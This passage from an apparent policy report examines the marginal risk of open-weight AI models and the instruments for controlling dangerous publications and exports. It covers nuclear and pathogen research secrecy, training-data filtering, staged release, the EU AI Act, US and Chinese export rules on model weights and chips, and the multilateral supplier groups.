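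Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain most from a publication because they are skilled enough to use it but couldn't have discovered the same thing themselves. People without substitutes don't always gain the most. A novice, for example, has no substitute for a paper on virology but can't do much with it. Model weights and finished programs take less skill to use, so they bring more people into the zone.

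The two papers disagree about how to treat other people's releases. Commey counts them among an adversary's substitutes, which makes withholding a model look less useful. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the argument that someone else will publish soon anyway, and should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The example with ten suppliers shows why they have a point. Commey's approach better predicts what one refusal will achieve, but no supplier would refuse if they all reasoned this way.

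### Marginal risk

The same disagreement runs through the debate about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what was already possible by other means. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. An analyst should:

1. say who might misuse the model and how;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
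3. describe the existing defences;
4. show what open models add;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six didn't show that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

In their own preliminary analysis, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images, because open models made it much easier for non-experts to depict a particular person, even though Photoshop had existed for years. Download figures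 from Civitai later supported their judgement about fake sexual images.

The first analysis is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. Closed models can do the same work, so someone would have to repeat the analysis with current models to know how much risk open release adds.

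#### How small steps add up

Marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. AI developers have been inconsistent about which they use. With the second baseline, total risk can become unacceptable even though each new model looks acceptable. For example, if each release made an attack 5% more likely than the last, 15 releases would double the likelihood. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can make any step look small by dividing it into smaller ones. It also points out that ten companies each adding 1% a month would together add about 10% a month.

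Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found comparisons with competitors, explicit or implied, in at least six of the 13 safety frameworks that AI organisations had published by October 2025. Such a clause can let a company weaken its safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's version allowed this only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards stayed stronger than the rival's.

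As in the first example, the reasoning is that closing a slow route gains little if a fast one stays open. But Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. If a terrorist knows only the most famous chatbot, its safeguards matter even if a less well-known model has none. Companies also struggle to judge their own models' abilities and safeguards, let alone a competitor's. And if every company follows the least careful one, its standards become the industry's.

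The newer *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) has a similar weakness. It recommends the strictest checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones and lighter checks for those well below. This saves effort on models that add little. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model that would have needed the strictest checks one year may get the lighter ones the next, even if society has done nothing to protect itself.

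The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends deciding first how much total risk is tolerable and keeping that limit fixed while comparing models. It also notes that better defences can keep the marginal risk low even as models improve. But as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, total risk is much harder to estimate than the difference in risk between two models, because catastrophes are rare and evidence is scarce. A fixed baseline such as 2023 avoids part of this problem, since it needs only a comparison and still reveals slow growth in risk. It would, however, exaggerate what a developer achieves by withholding one more model when people can already download one nearly as good.

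## Instruments for publication and open release

Nobody can recall published copies, so most instruments for this route have to work before publication, while a government, funder, editor or developer can still decide what to release and who receives it. After publication, governments can only restrict what users still need, such as computers, or where they may use what they have downloaded.

### Secrecy and fundamental research

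A government can classify information and punish people who disclose it. It normally classifies work by its own employees and contractors. But under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

In 1979 the government tried to enforce this rule against *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin. The magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no access to secrets, who had worked out the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from textbooks, interviews and tours of weapons plants. In March a federal judge blocked publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that only a country with a large industry could use it, but he feared that it might help such a country get the bomb sooner. In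 September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Chuck Hansen, that contained similar information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

The court order delayed the article by about six months. By suing, the government also suggested that Morland was broadly right. No higher court ruled on whether a government may suppress what a citizen works out from public sources, so the question is still open. Publication probably did little harm, because a country that wanted a hydrogen bomb still had to produce the materials for it.

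Most research is never classified. In 1982 a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson examined fears that the Soviet Union was exploiting American science. It found that a lot of technology was leaking, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication. Three years later President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which is still the basis of American policy. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and says these results should remain unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that wants to control them for national security reasons should classify the work.

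Export law has a matching exemption for fundamental research. Universities rely on it because of the deemed export rule, under which someone who shares controlled technology with a foreigner has exported it, even if neither of them leaves the country. Without the exemption, a professor might need a licence before discussing some results with a foreign student.

The Corson panel's evidence supports openness for the kind of capability the Soviet Union wanted, which depended on factories and equipment. It is much less relevant to research whose results other people can use with little equipment. NSDD-189 also gives officials only two choices, to keep research secret or leave it unrestricted, and dangerous work in biology often seems to need something in between.

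### Conditions on pathogen research

Funders can act before an experiment begins. In 2012 the US government told its agencies to review seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. From 2014 to 2017 it paused funding for some work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and then replaced the pause with a review of the riskiest proposals. Only a handful of projects went through that review in its first five years, either because few scientists proposed such work or because the agencies referred too little of it.

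A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Scientists and their institutions would have identified worrying projects, and the funding agency would have ruled on the most dangerous ones. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also ended federal funding in China, Iran and other "countries of concern" for dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. It suspended such funding elsewhere until the new policy was ready. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal money for life-science research for up to five years.

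The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, asked scientists to identify affected projects and suspended dozens of them. The penalty had become harsher while it was still unsettled what would trigger it, so cautious institutions may drop harmless work too.

If a funder stops an experiment, there is no paper to suppress later. But nobody has measured how many dangerous results funding conditions have prevented, and conditions on federal grants don't bind privately funded laboratories. The order asked officials for a strategy to cover those laboratories too.

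China may restrict this field through export law. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes an October 2026 draft that would prohibit exporting techniques for gain-of-function modification of pathogens. The draft exempts AI technology that is already public, but Akin mentions no such exemption for biology. It is therefore unclear how the ban would affect a Chinese scientist who wants to publish.

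### Journals and graded access

Journal editors usually see research once it is finished. In 2003 the editors of leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that they might sometimes reject or change a paper whose dangers outweighed its benefits. Editors seldom had to make that decision. When David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals in 2011, fewer than one in ten of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use research, and even fewer had reviewed a paper on such research in the previous five years. Researchers can also post a preprint before a journal reviews their work, as happened with the thousands of papers that Sharma and colleagues screened.

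In December 2011, an American advisory board recommended that two papers on H5N1 bird flu be published with their findings but without their methods. Public health laboratories might have needed the missing details, and there was no workable system for deciding who should get them. The board reconsidered in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full that year. The Dutch government made one of the research teams apply for an export licence before publishing, and granted it. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, finding that European export law can sometimes apply to a scientific manuscript. An appeal court set the judgment aside two years later without settling that question.

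Withholding a detail for a limited time has worked better. In 2013 scientists in California reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin and left out its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against it. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin worked, and the sequence became public. Commey recommends tying delays to defences in this way for AI models.

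*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), published in *Science*, describes a way to share the missing details. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to recognise sequences from dangerous organisms. The researchers used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins into more than 70,000 variants with altered sequences but similar predicted structures. They tested four screening programs on these variants, and some of the programs missed many of them. The makers improved the software before the paper came out, and the improved programs caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their function.

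The paper describes the weakness openly, but readers must apply for access to the data and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, checks who applicants are and what they want the material for, and the more dangerous files have stricter conditions. This lets a publisher screen recipients much as a seller can screen customers.

The study is good evidence that researchers can repair a flaw before they announce it, but weaker evidence that graded access keeps the data from a skilled attacker. Such an attacker could use the same free tools to make new variants, so the restriction hinders them less than it would a novice. The researchers also assessed the variants only by computer and did not make the proteins for this test, so they could not tell how many would have been harmful.

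### Filtering and testing before release

AI developers can remove dangerous material from the training data before training a model. To measure the effect, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters in *Deep Ignorance*, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about dangerous biology. To find these texts, they searched for suspicious terms and then had a small language model judge the documents that contained them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

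The filtered models did little better than guessing on a test of hazardous biology, but about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards. This is an advantage for open models, whose users can remove ordinary safeguards cheaply. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China put the cost of removing them from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

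The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt, so a user with the right documents could get around part of the protection. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might fill more of the gaps by reasoning from ordinary biology. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than dangerous biology, since much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to repair it.

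Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They give no before-and-after test scores, so it is hard to say how much the changes achieved. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that leaving offensive cyber material out of training was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but couldn't remove the risk entirely.

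Testing an open model before release should include testing what users could turn it into. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "high" danger level. In biology, it did slightly better than existing open models.

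This test is more useful than checking whether the model refuses dangerous requests, because refusals are the easiest safeguard to remove. But it measures only what OpenAI's researchers achieved with the methods of 2025, and people will be able to use better methods on the same weights for years. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the test and made the decision.

### Staged release

A developer can also release a model gradually and watch what people do with it. OpenAI introduced this approach with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. Because it feared the model would be used for fake news and spam, it first published only the smallest of four versions, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers tested whether readers believed the generated texts and whether software could detect them. OpenAI reported in November that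 it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

This doesn't prove that the delay prevented any harm. Most people had little use for such a model in 2019, and two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy in August after spending about $50,000 on computing. The staged release did give researchers nine months to study the smaller versions. It would have offered less protection against a determined adversary, who could have copied the students' approach.

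Meta tried a different kind of staged release in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. Someone posted them on a public forum within about a week. Approved users can leak weights as easily as a dissatisfied employee can, so the risk of a leak depends on the number of recipients as well as the care taken in choosing them.

Developers now often offer hosted access before they release the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. UK AISI and CAISI published their first test results between those dates. The agencies could warn defenders but had no power to postpone the release. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai used the interval before releasing GLM-5.3's weights to alert organisations to weaknesses in their systems,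 which came closer to giving defenders a real head start, though a short one.

### The European AI Act

The European Union makes some of these precautions compulsory. Its AI Act sets different rules for open models depending on how powerful they are. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free licence doesn't have to prepare some of the technical documents that other developers must give regulators and customers. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

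The exemption for open models ends if the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The developer then has to evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, estimates that the largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, above the European threshold.

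A restrictive licence can also end the exemption. In its guidelines of July 2025 the Commission said a licence isn't open if it limits use to research or charges companies above a certain size. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Developers who use such licences may therefore have to prepare the full documents even for weaker models.

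These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to enforce them only since August 2026, so there is very little evidence of their effect. They also suit hosted models better than open ones, because a developer can't repair downloaded copies after an incident. For an open model, most of the protection has to come from the evaluation before release.

### The published exclusion and closed weights

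American export law leaves more to the developer's discretion. Because it exempts published information (the "published exclusion"), it can treat a cautious release more strictly than a reckless one. A developer may need a licence to send controlled software to ten chosen foreign laboratories, but may not need one to post it publicly.

The Biden administration kept this distinction in the first American export rule for model weights, written in January 2025. As Perkins Coie explain, the rule required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to any other country. It did not cover open-weight models. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also left out closed models weaker than the best open one, even if their training exceeded that threshold.

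The second exemption narrowed the control as open models improved. If someone in China published a better open model, an American company might no longer need a licence for a closed model of the same strength. This made sense for protecting an American lead, since there is little point in guarding something that anyone can download. But it did nothing about the danger from the open model itself. In principle, an American company could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its weights.

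The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, said the new administration was not enforcing the controls on model weights.

Even strict controls on weights would not cover everything a model can supply. An article in Just Security points out that advanced models can probably write export-controlled technical information. American export rules are designed for cases where a known person sends a fixed document to another known person. With an open model, the user can generate the document at home without anyone sending it.

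### The free-speech constraint

American officials could add further exceptions to the published exclusion, as they did for printable gun files. Whether they could require a licence to publish model weights depends partly on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning rules that require people to get permission before they speak.

The closest precedents concern encryption, which the United States once treated as a weapon in its export rules. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a book containing encryption programs but required a licence for a disk with the same programs on it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his own encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, two to one. The panel reasoned that programmers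 use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, without firm deadlines or adequate court review.

The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling. In January 2000 the government largely exempted published encryption code from licensing, and the rehearing never produced a decision. That year, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Other judges have accepted that code is speech but allowed tighter regulation of what it does when someone runs it.

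Defense Distributed made a similar argument about its gun files, with less success. It sued the State Department in 2015, and in 2016 an appeals court refused to let it publish while the case continued. The judges gave priority to national security and did not decide whether the files were speech. The Trump administration agreed in a 2018 settlement to allow publication, but several states sued and blocked the settlement. The Commerce Department later took over responsibility for most such files and kept the ready-to-use ones under export control.

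Model weights fit neither case well. They are billions of numbers that nobody reads as text, so they resemble a finished program more than the source code in Bernstein's case. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and developers publish them partly to share that knowledge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether the First Amendment protects weights, and that any licensing system should include its protections regardless.

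The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, when it held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to defend a ban, and accept a prompt ruling from a judge. A weights licence with these safeguards would be slower and more expensive to administer, but a court would be less likely to strike it down in the middle of an emergency. The unpublished letter that the Commerce Department used to restrict two hosted Anthropic models in June 2026 had no such safeguards on its face.

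A ban on foreign model weights might still raise the same constitutional problem. A Chinese company abroad can claim little protection under the American constitution, but the Supreme Court has recognised since 1965 that Americans have a right to receive information from other countries.

### Where export controls can still bind

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, therefore looks for other ways the government can intervene. According to the summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, Khawam thinks export controls can meaningfully reduce the risk if they apply to computing power and to services that help users customise models. Controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles, and open models will probably stay widely available whatever the United States does.

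The argument is strongest for the largest models, whose users have to buy or rent specialised chips. A company that adapts a model for a customer also knows who the customer is, and both kinds of supplier can refuse to serve someone. The argument is weaker for a model that runs on a home computer. A foreign cloud company may also serve a customer that an American one turns away. As hardware gets cheaper and small models improve, such controls will no longer cover a given level of capability.

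Some critics oppose any export controls on open models. Another article in Just Security predicts that such controls would be easy to get around and would damage American influence, and it recommends choosing how to release each model based on its risks. That leaves open who should choose. If developers choose, the proposal amounts to the voluntary testing and staged release that companies already practice. A regulator with that power would face the same free-speech objections as licensing.

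### The American dispute of 2026

The release of Kimi K3 turned these questions into a public dispute. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction Chinese AI companies that had stolen technology through distillation. On 22 July, more than 200 startups wrote to the administration to oppose an outright ban on open models, according to *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* in The Indian Express. They feared a ban would weaken them and leave a few large companies with a monopoly.

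Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a joint letter. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI. More joined later, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts the total at more than 70, including Google.

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. It opposes a ban because defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use, and because open models let companies control their own data, avoid depending on one supplier and use cheap models for simple tasks. It also argues that closed models can fail, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) quotes its warning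 that outsiders may be unable to detect such failures. The signatories call distillation a common and often legitimate technique, and want the government to pursue unlawful copying through targeted measures.

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in supports the argument about defenders. The claim that outside researchers make open models safer is only partly convincing, because the faults they find remain in copies already in use. Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on.

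Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded separately a few days later. He had long been uneasy about open release and told a Senate hearing in 2023 that the growing scale of open models was leading down a dangerous path. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because open models compete with Claude on price. But closed models do allow some oversight. For example, CBS News reported that Anthropic had found and banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them so easily. That is too strong for casual users, many of whom won't bother to bypass the safeguards, and for models that never learned the dangerous material.

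The policy analyst Dean Ball objected on economic grounds that open models slow progress by discouraging investment in better ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that he misunderstood how markets create value and that governments should preserve a mix of open and closed models. Slower progress would not obviously be bad for security, though, so Ball's objection and Amodei's concern don't necessarily support the same policy.

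Several writers looked for a compromise. Tech Policy Press agreed with the companies that a ban was a terrible idea but said that open models should have to meet the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggested that American laboratories publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in exchange for the antitrust protection they want so they can cooperate against theft and other threats. But the institute says that few models would be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish.

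The case for American open models rests on the assumption that users will otherwise choose Chinese ones. Just Security has argued that ending American releases would probably not slow China and would redirect the spread of open AI towards Chinese models. The available figures make this plausible. In August 2026, open models received 60% of American requests, measured in tokens, through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that most of those models were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen on cheap models, but its figures also leave out everyone who runs a model privately.

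#### What the House committees recommended

The two House committees that blamed distillation for much of China's progress also made 12 recommendations in November 2026. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, they want a national initiative to build American open models, with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. They would also ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, in an order made public in October. Yeni Şafak adds that the committees want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and prevent federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

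The committees compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American telephone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it. The committees expect AI models to be harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products. The maker of the programming tool Cursor, one of the companies they studied, had built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

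Uren welcomes the plan for American models but finds the report vague about how Chinese models affect the companies that use them. The report's warning that ordinary tests might miss a hidden fault applies to any AI system. DoorDash already treated the Chinese models' output as untrustworthy and checked files for tampering.

Bans on use can reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they do very little to stop foreign criminals, who don't work on federal contracts and can still download the weights. The committees' strongest example of misuse involves such criminals. In late September and early October 2026 an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. According to Ding and Anderson, the American security company CrowdStrike separately reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's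 model against organisations in 14 countries. These cases are better evidence of real misuse than the forum discussions about GLM-5.2, although neither shows what the attackers could have done with another model.

#### The disclosure proposal

The Trump administration was considering a milder measure in November. A Reuters report in Hindustan Times says the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Officials hoped the publicity would discourage companies from using the models without a formal ban. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a rule.

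John Moolenaar, who chairs one of the House committees, welcomed it. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, said it ran only a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved providers in the United States. The government would also have to explain its own use, because Reuters had found an Alibaba model on a federal website for searching proposed regulations. A disclosure rule could help investigators find out how widely companies use Chinese models, which the committees say is hard to track, but it would not show whether a particular use was dangerous.

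### China's own limits

Chinese officials have also begun to worry about how freely their country's models spread. In July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce was reportedly discussing controls on weights and training data with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. The same month, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source" but warned about AI's advance, The Wire China reports.

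On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The proposal would ban the export of systems that generate malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure or government networks. It would require a licence to export some tools that find software flaws, as well as the weights of the most powerful models. Like the European law and the abandoned American rule, the draft defines these models partly by the amount of computing used to train them.

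| Rule | Status | Which models | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Above 10²⁵ calculations, or designated by the Commission | Full safety duties apply |
| American rule of January 2025 | Rescinded in May 2025 | Closed models above 10²⁶ calculations | Exempt |
| Chinese draft of October 2026 | Proposed | At least 10²⁶ calculations, at least two trillion parameters, or among the world's top ten in certain capabilities | Exempt once public; automatic approval possible for open-sourcing |

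According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ calculations by October, but four released since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, had at least two trillion parameters. A developer could stay just below two trillion parameters by designing a smaller model. The top-ten test is harder to avoid and harder to predict, since the draft doesn't specify a ranking and rankings differ.

China's exemption for published technology resembles the American one, but its effect on a new release is less certain. A model is exempt once it is public, but putting it online for the first time also sends it abroad. The possibility of automatic approval for open-sourcing suggests that officials may treat that first upload as an export. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, says in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* that developers would effectively get approval as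 soon as they filed. If so, the government would have a record of each release without stopping it, but it could later end automatic approval. Thorbecke reads the draft similarly in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing could stop open releases but is not doing so now.

Exporters already have to register any export of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk notes that the form covers exports without a contract, which may be meant to include open releases. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December.

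The draft may have pushed developers in different directions before becoming law. ChinaTalk points out that they have a reason to publish large models quickly, while published weights are still clearly exempt. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba did the opposite, launching its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Alibaba may also have wanted to earn more from hosted access, so the timing alone doesn't show that the draft was the cause. If other Chinese developers also withhold weights, the free substitutes that make an American developer's restraint look pointless will arrive more slowly.

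## Instruments for trade in goods

Governments have more chances to stop a sale of goods than to stop a publication. The exporter, the shipper and customs officers handle an order before it reaches the buyer. Officials can visit the buyer afterwards, and a buyer who needs spare parts or more stock has to order again.

### One order from start to finish

An American company that wants to sell servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips to an internet company in China first has to classify the goods, which means checking whether they are on the US government's control list. The list defines AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips with a TPP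 of 4,800 or more are on the list, so the company needs a licence to send the servers to China.

The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs most American export controls. Officials there and in other departments look at who owns the buyer, whether it works for the military and what it wants the chips for. Until January 2026 they would have started from a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

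ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) warns that merely collecting the information for a license application is costly. The seller has to show that its sales to China stay under a volume cap and that the buyer checks its own customers, and it has to identify who will use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test the chips before they go to China, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Applications to ship the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to go through the United States first, where the government takes 25% of the sale.

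An American licence may not be enough to get chips into China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, after China had approved the imports. Each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

When the goods leave, the exporter declares them to customs, which can hold a shipment if the papers don't match the licence. Officials may later visit the buyer to check that the goods are where they should be. These visits need the host government's permission, and the officials can be deceived. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* (2026), prosecutors in a case against three people associated with the server maker allege that smugglers used dummy servers and misleading documents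 to hide where the real servers had gone.

### The supplier groups

A government achieves little by refusing an export if a company in another country can fill the order, so supplier countries coordinate their control lists in four informal groups.

| Group | Began | Members | Goods covered | Some important non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Nuclear material and equipment, and related dual-use goods | India, Israel, Pakistan |
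| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 countries and the EU | Chemicals, pathogens and equipment for making weapons from them | China, Russia |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Missiles, large drones and their parts | China, Israel |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms and other dual-use goods | China, Israel |

All four groups decide by consensus, so a single member can block a change to its group's list. Each government decides on its own licences, and the groups have no penalties for a member that approves a dangerous sale. In most of them, members tell one another about refusals and agree to consult before approving essentially the same sale, which makes it harder for a refused buyer to turn to another member. The Wassenaar Arrangement is weaker on this point because its members only report afterwards that they have approved a sale another member refused.

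The lists have often grown after a failure. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed because India had used a Canadian reactor, meant for peaceful purposes, to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The group agreed on a list of dual-use goods only in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had bought.

Agreement on new controls has become harder since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and has blocked additions to its control list. In 2024 the United States and several other members began to control exports of quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment through matching national rules instead. The EU added similar items to its own list in 2025. China's absence from three of the export control groups is probably a bigger gap, given how much of the world's electronics and chemicals it makes.

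None of the groups has adopted the American limits on AI chips, but the United States can control chips from Taiwanese factories through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some goods that companies make abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this method to more chipmaking equipment. The method does not require consensus, but it works only while foreign factories depend on American technology and their governments tolerate the rule.

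### Catch-all controls and Resolution 1540

No list can name every pump or tube that a weapons programme might use, so catch-all controls require a licence for unlisted goods if the end use or end user is dangerous. Under European law, officials can tell an exporter that a particular order needs a licence, and an exporter who already knows of a dangerous use must report it.

A German case shows the value of such a rule and its limits. In April 2003 a ship left Hamburg with 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes that would have fitted gas centrifuges. The exporter said they were for a Chinese aircraft company, but German officials suspected the real customer was North Korea and had told him not to ship them without a licence. He shipped them anyway. The authorities had the cargo taken off in Egypt, and a German court later sent him to prison. The officials could act because they knew about the order,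 but an exporter who suspects nothing, like the makers of many of the Khan network's parts, has no reason to consult them.

The exposure of that network led the UN Security Council to adopt Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It requires every country, including those outside the supplier groups, to control the export, transit and brokering of goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Malaysia, where a factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan, passed a law imposing such controls in 2010. But the resolution contains no common list of goods and no penalty for countries that do little, and the UN committee that monitors it relies largely on governments' own reports. Poor countries may also have too few customs officers to enforce a good law.

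### Measuring the delay

Export controls rarely stop a determined state permanently, so their main benefit is probably delay. Measuring that delay requires knowing how quickly the state's programme would have advanced without the controls, which nobody can observe.

Jacques Hymans compared nuclear weapons projects in a 2012 article in *Foreign Affairs*. All seven countries that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years on average. Export controls could explain the slowdown, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group also dates from the 1970s, but Hymans attributes it to bad management in the later states, many of which had weak institutions. His comparison can't separate the two explanations, and it may understate the delay because the averages leave out failed projects.

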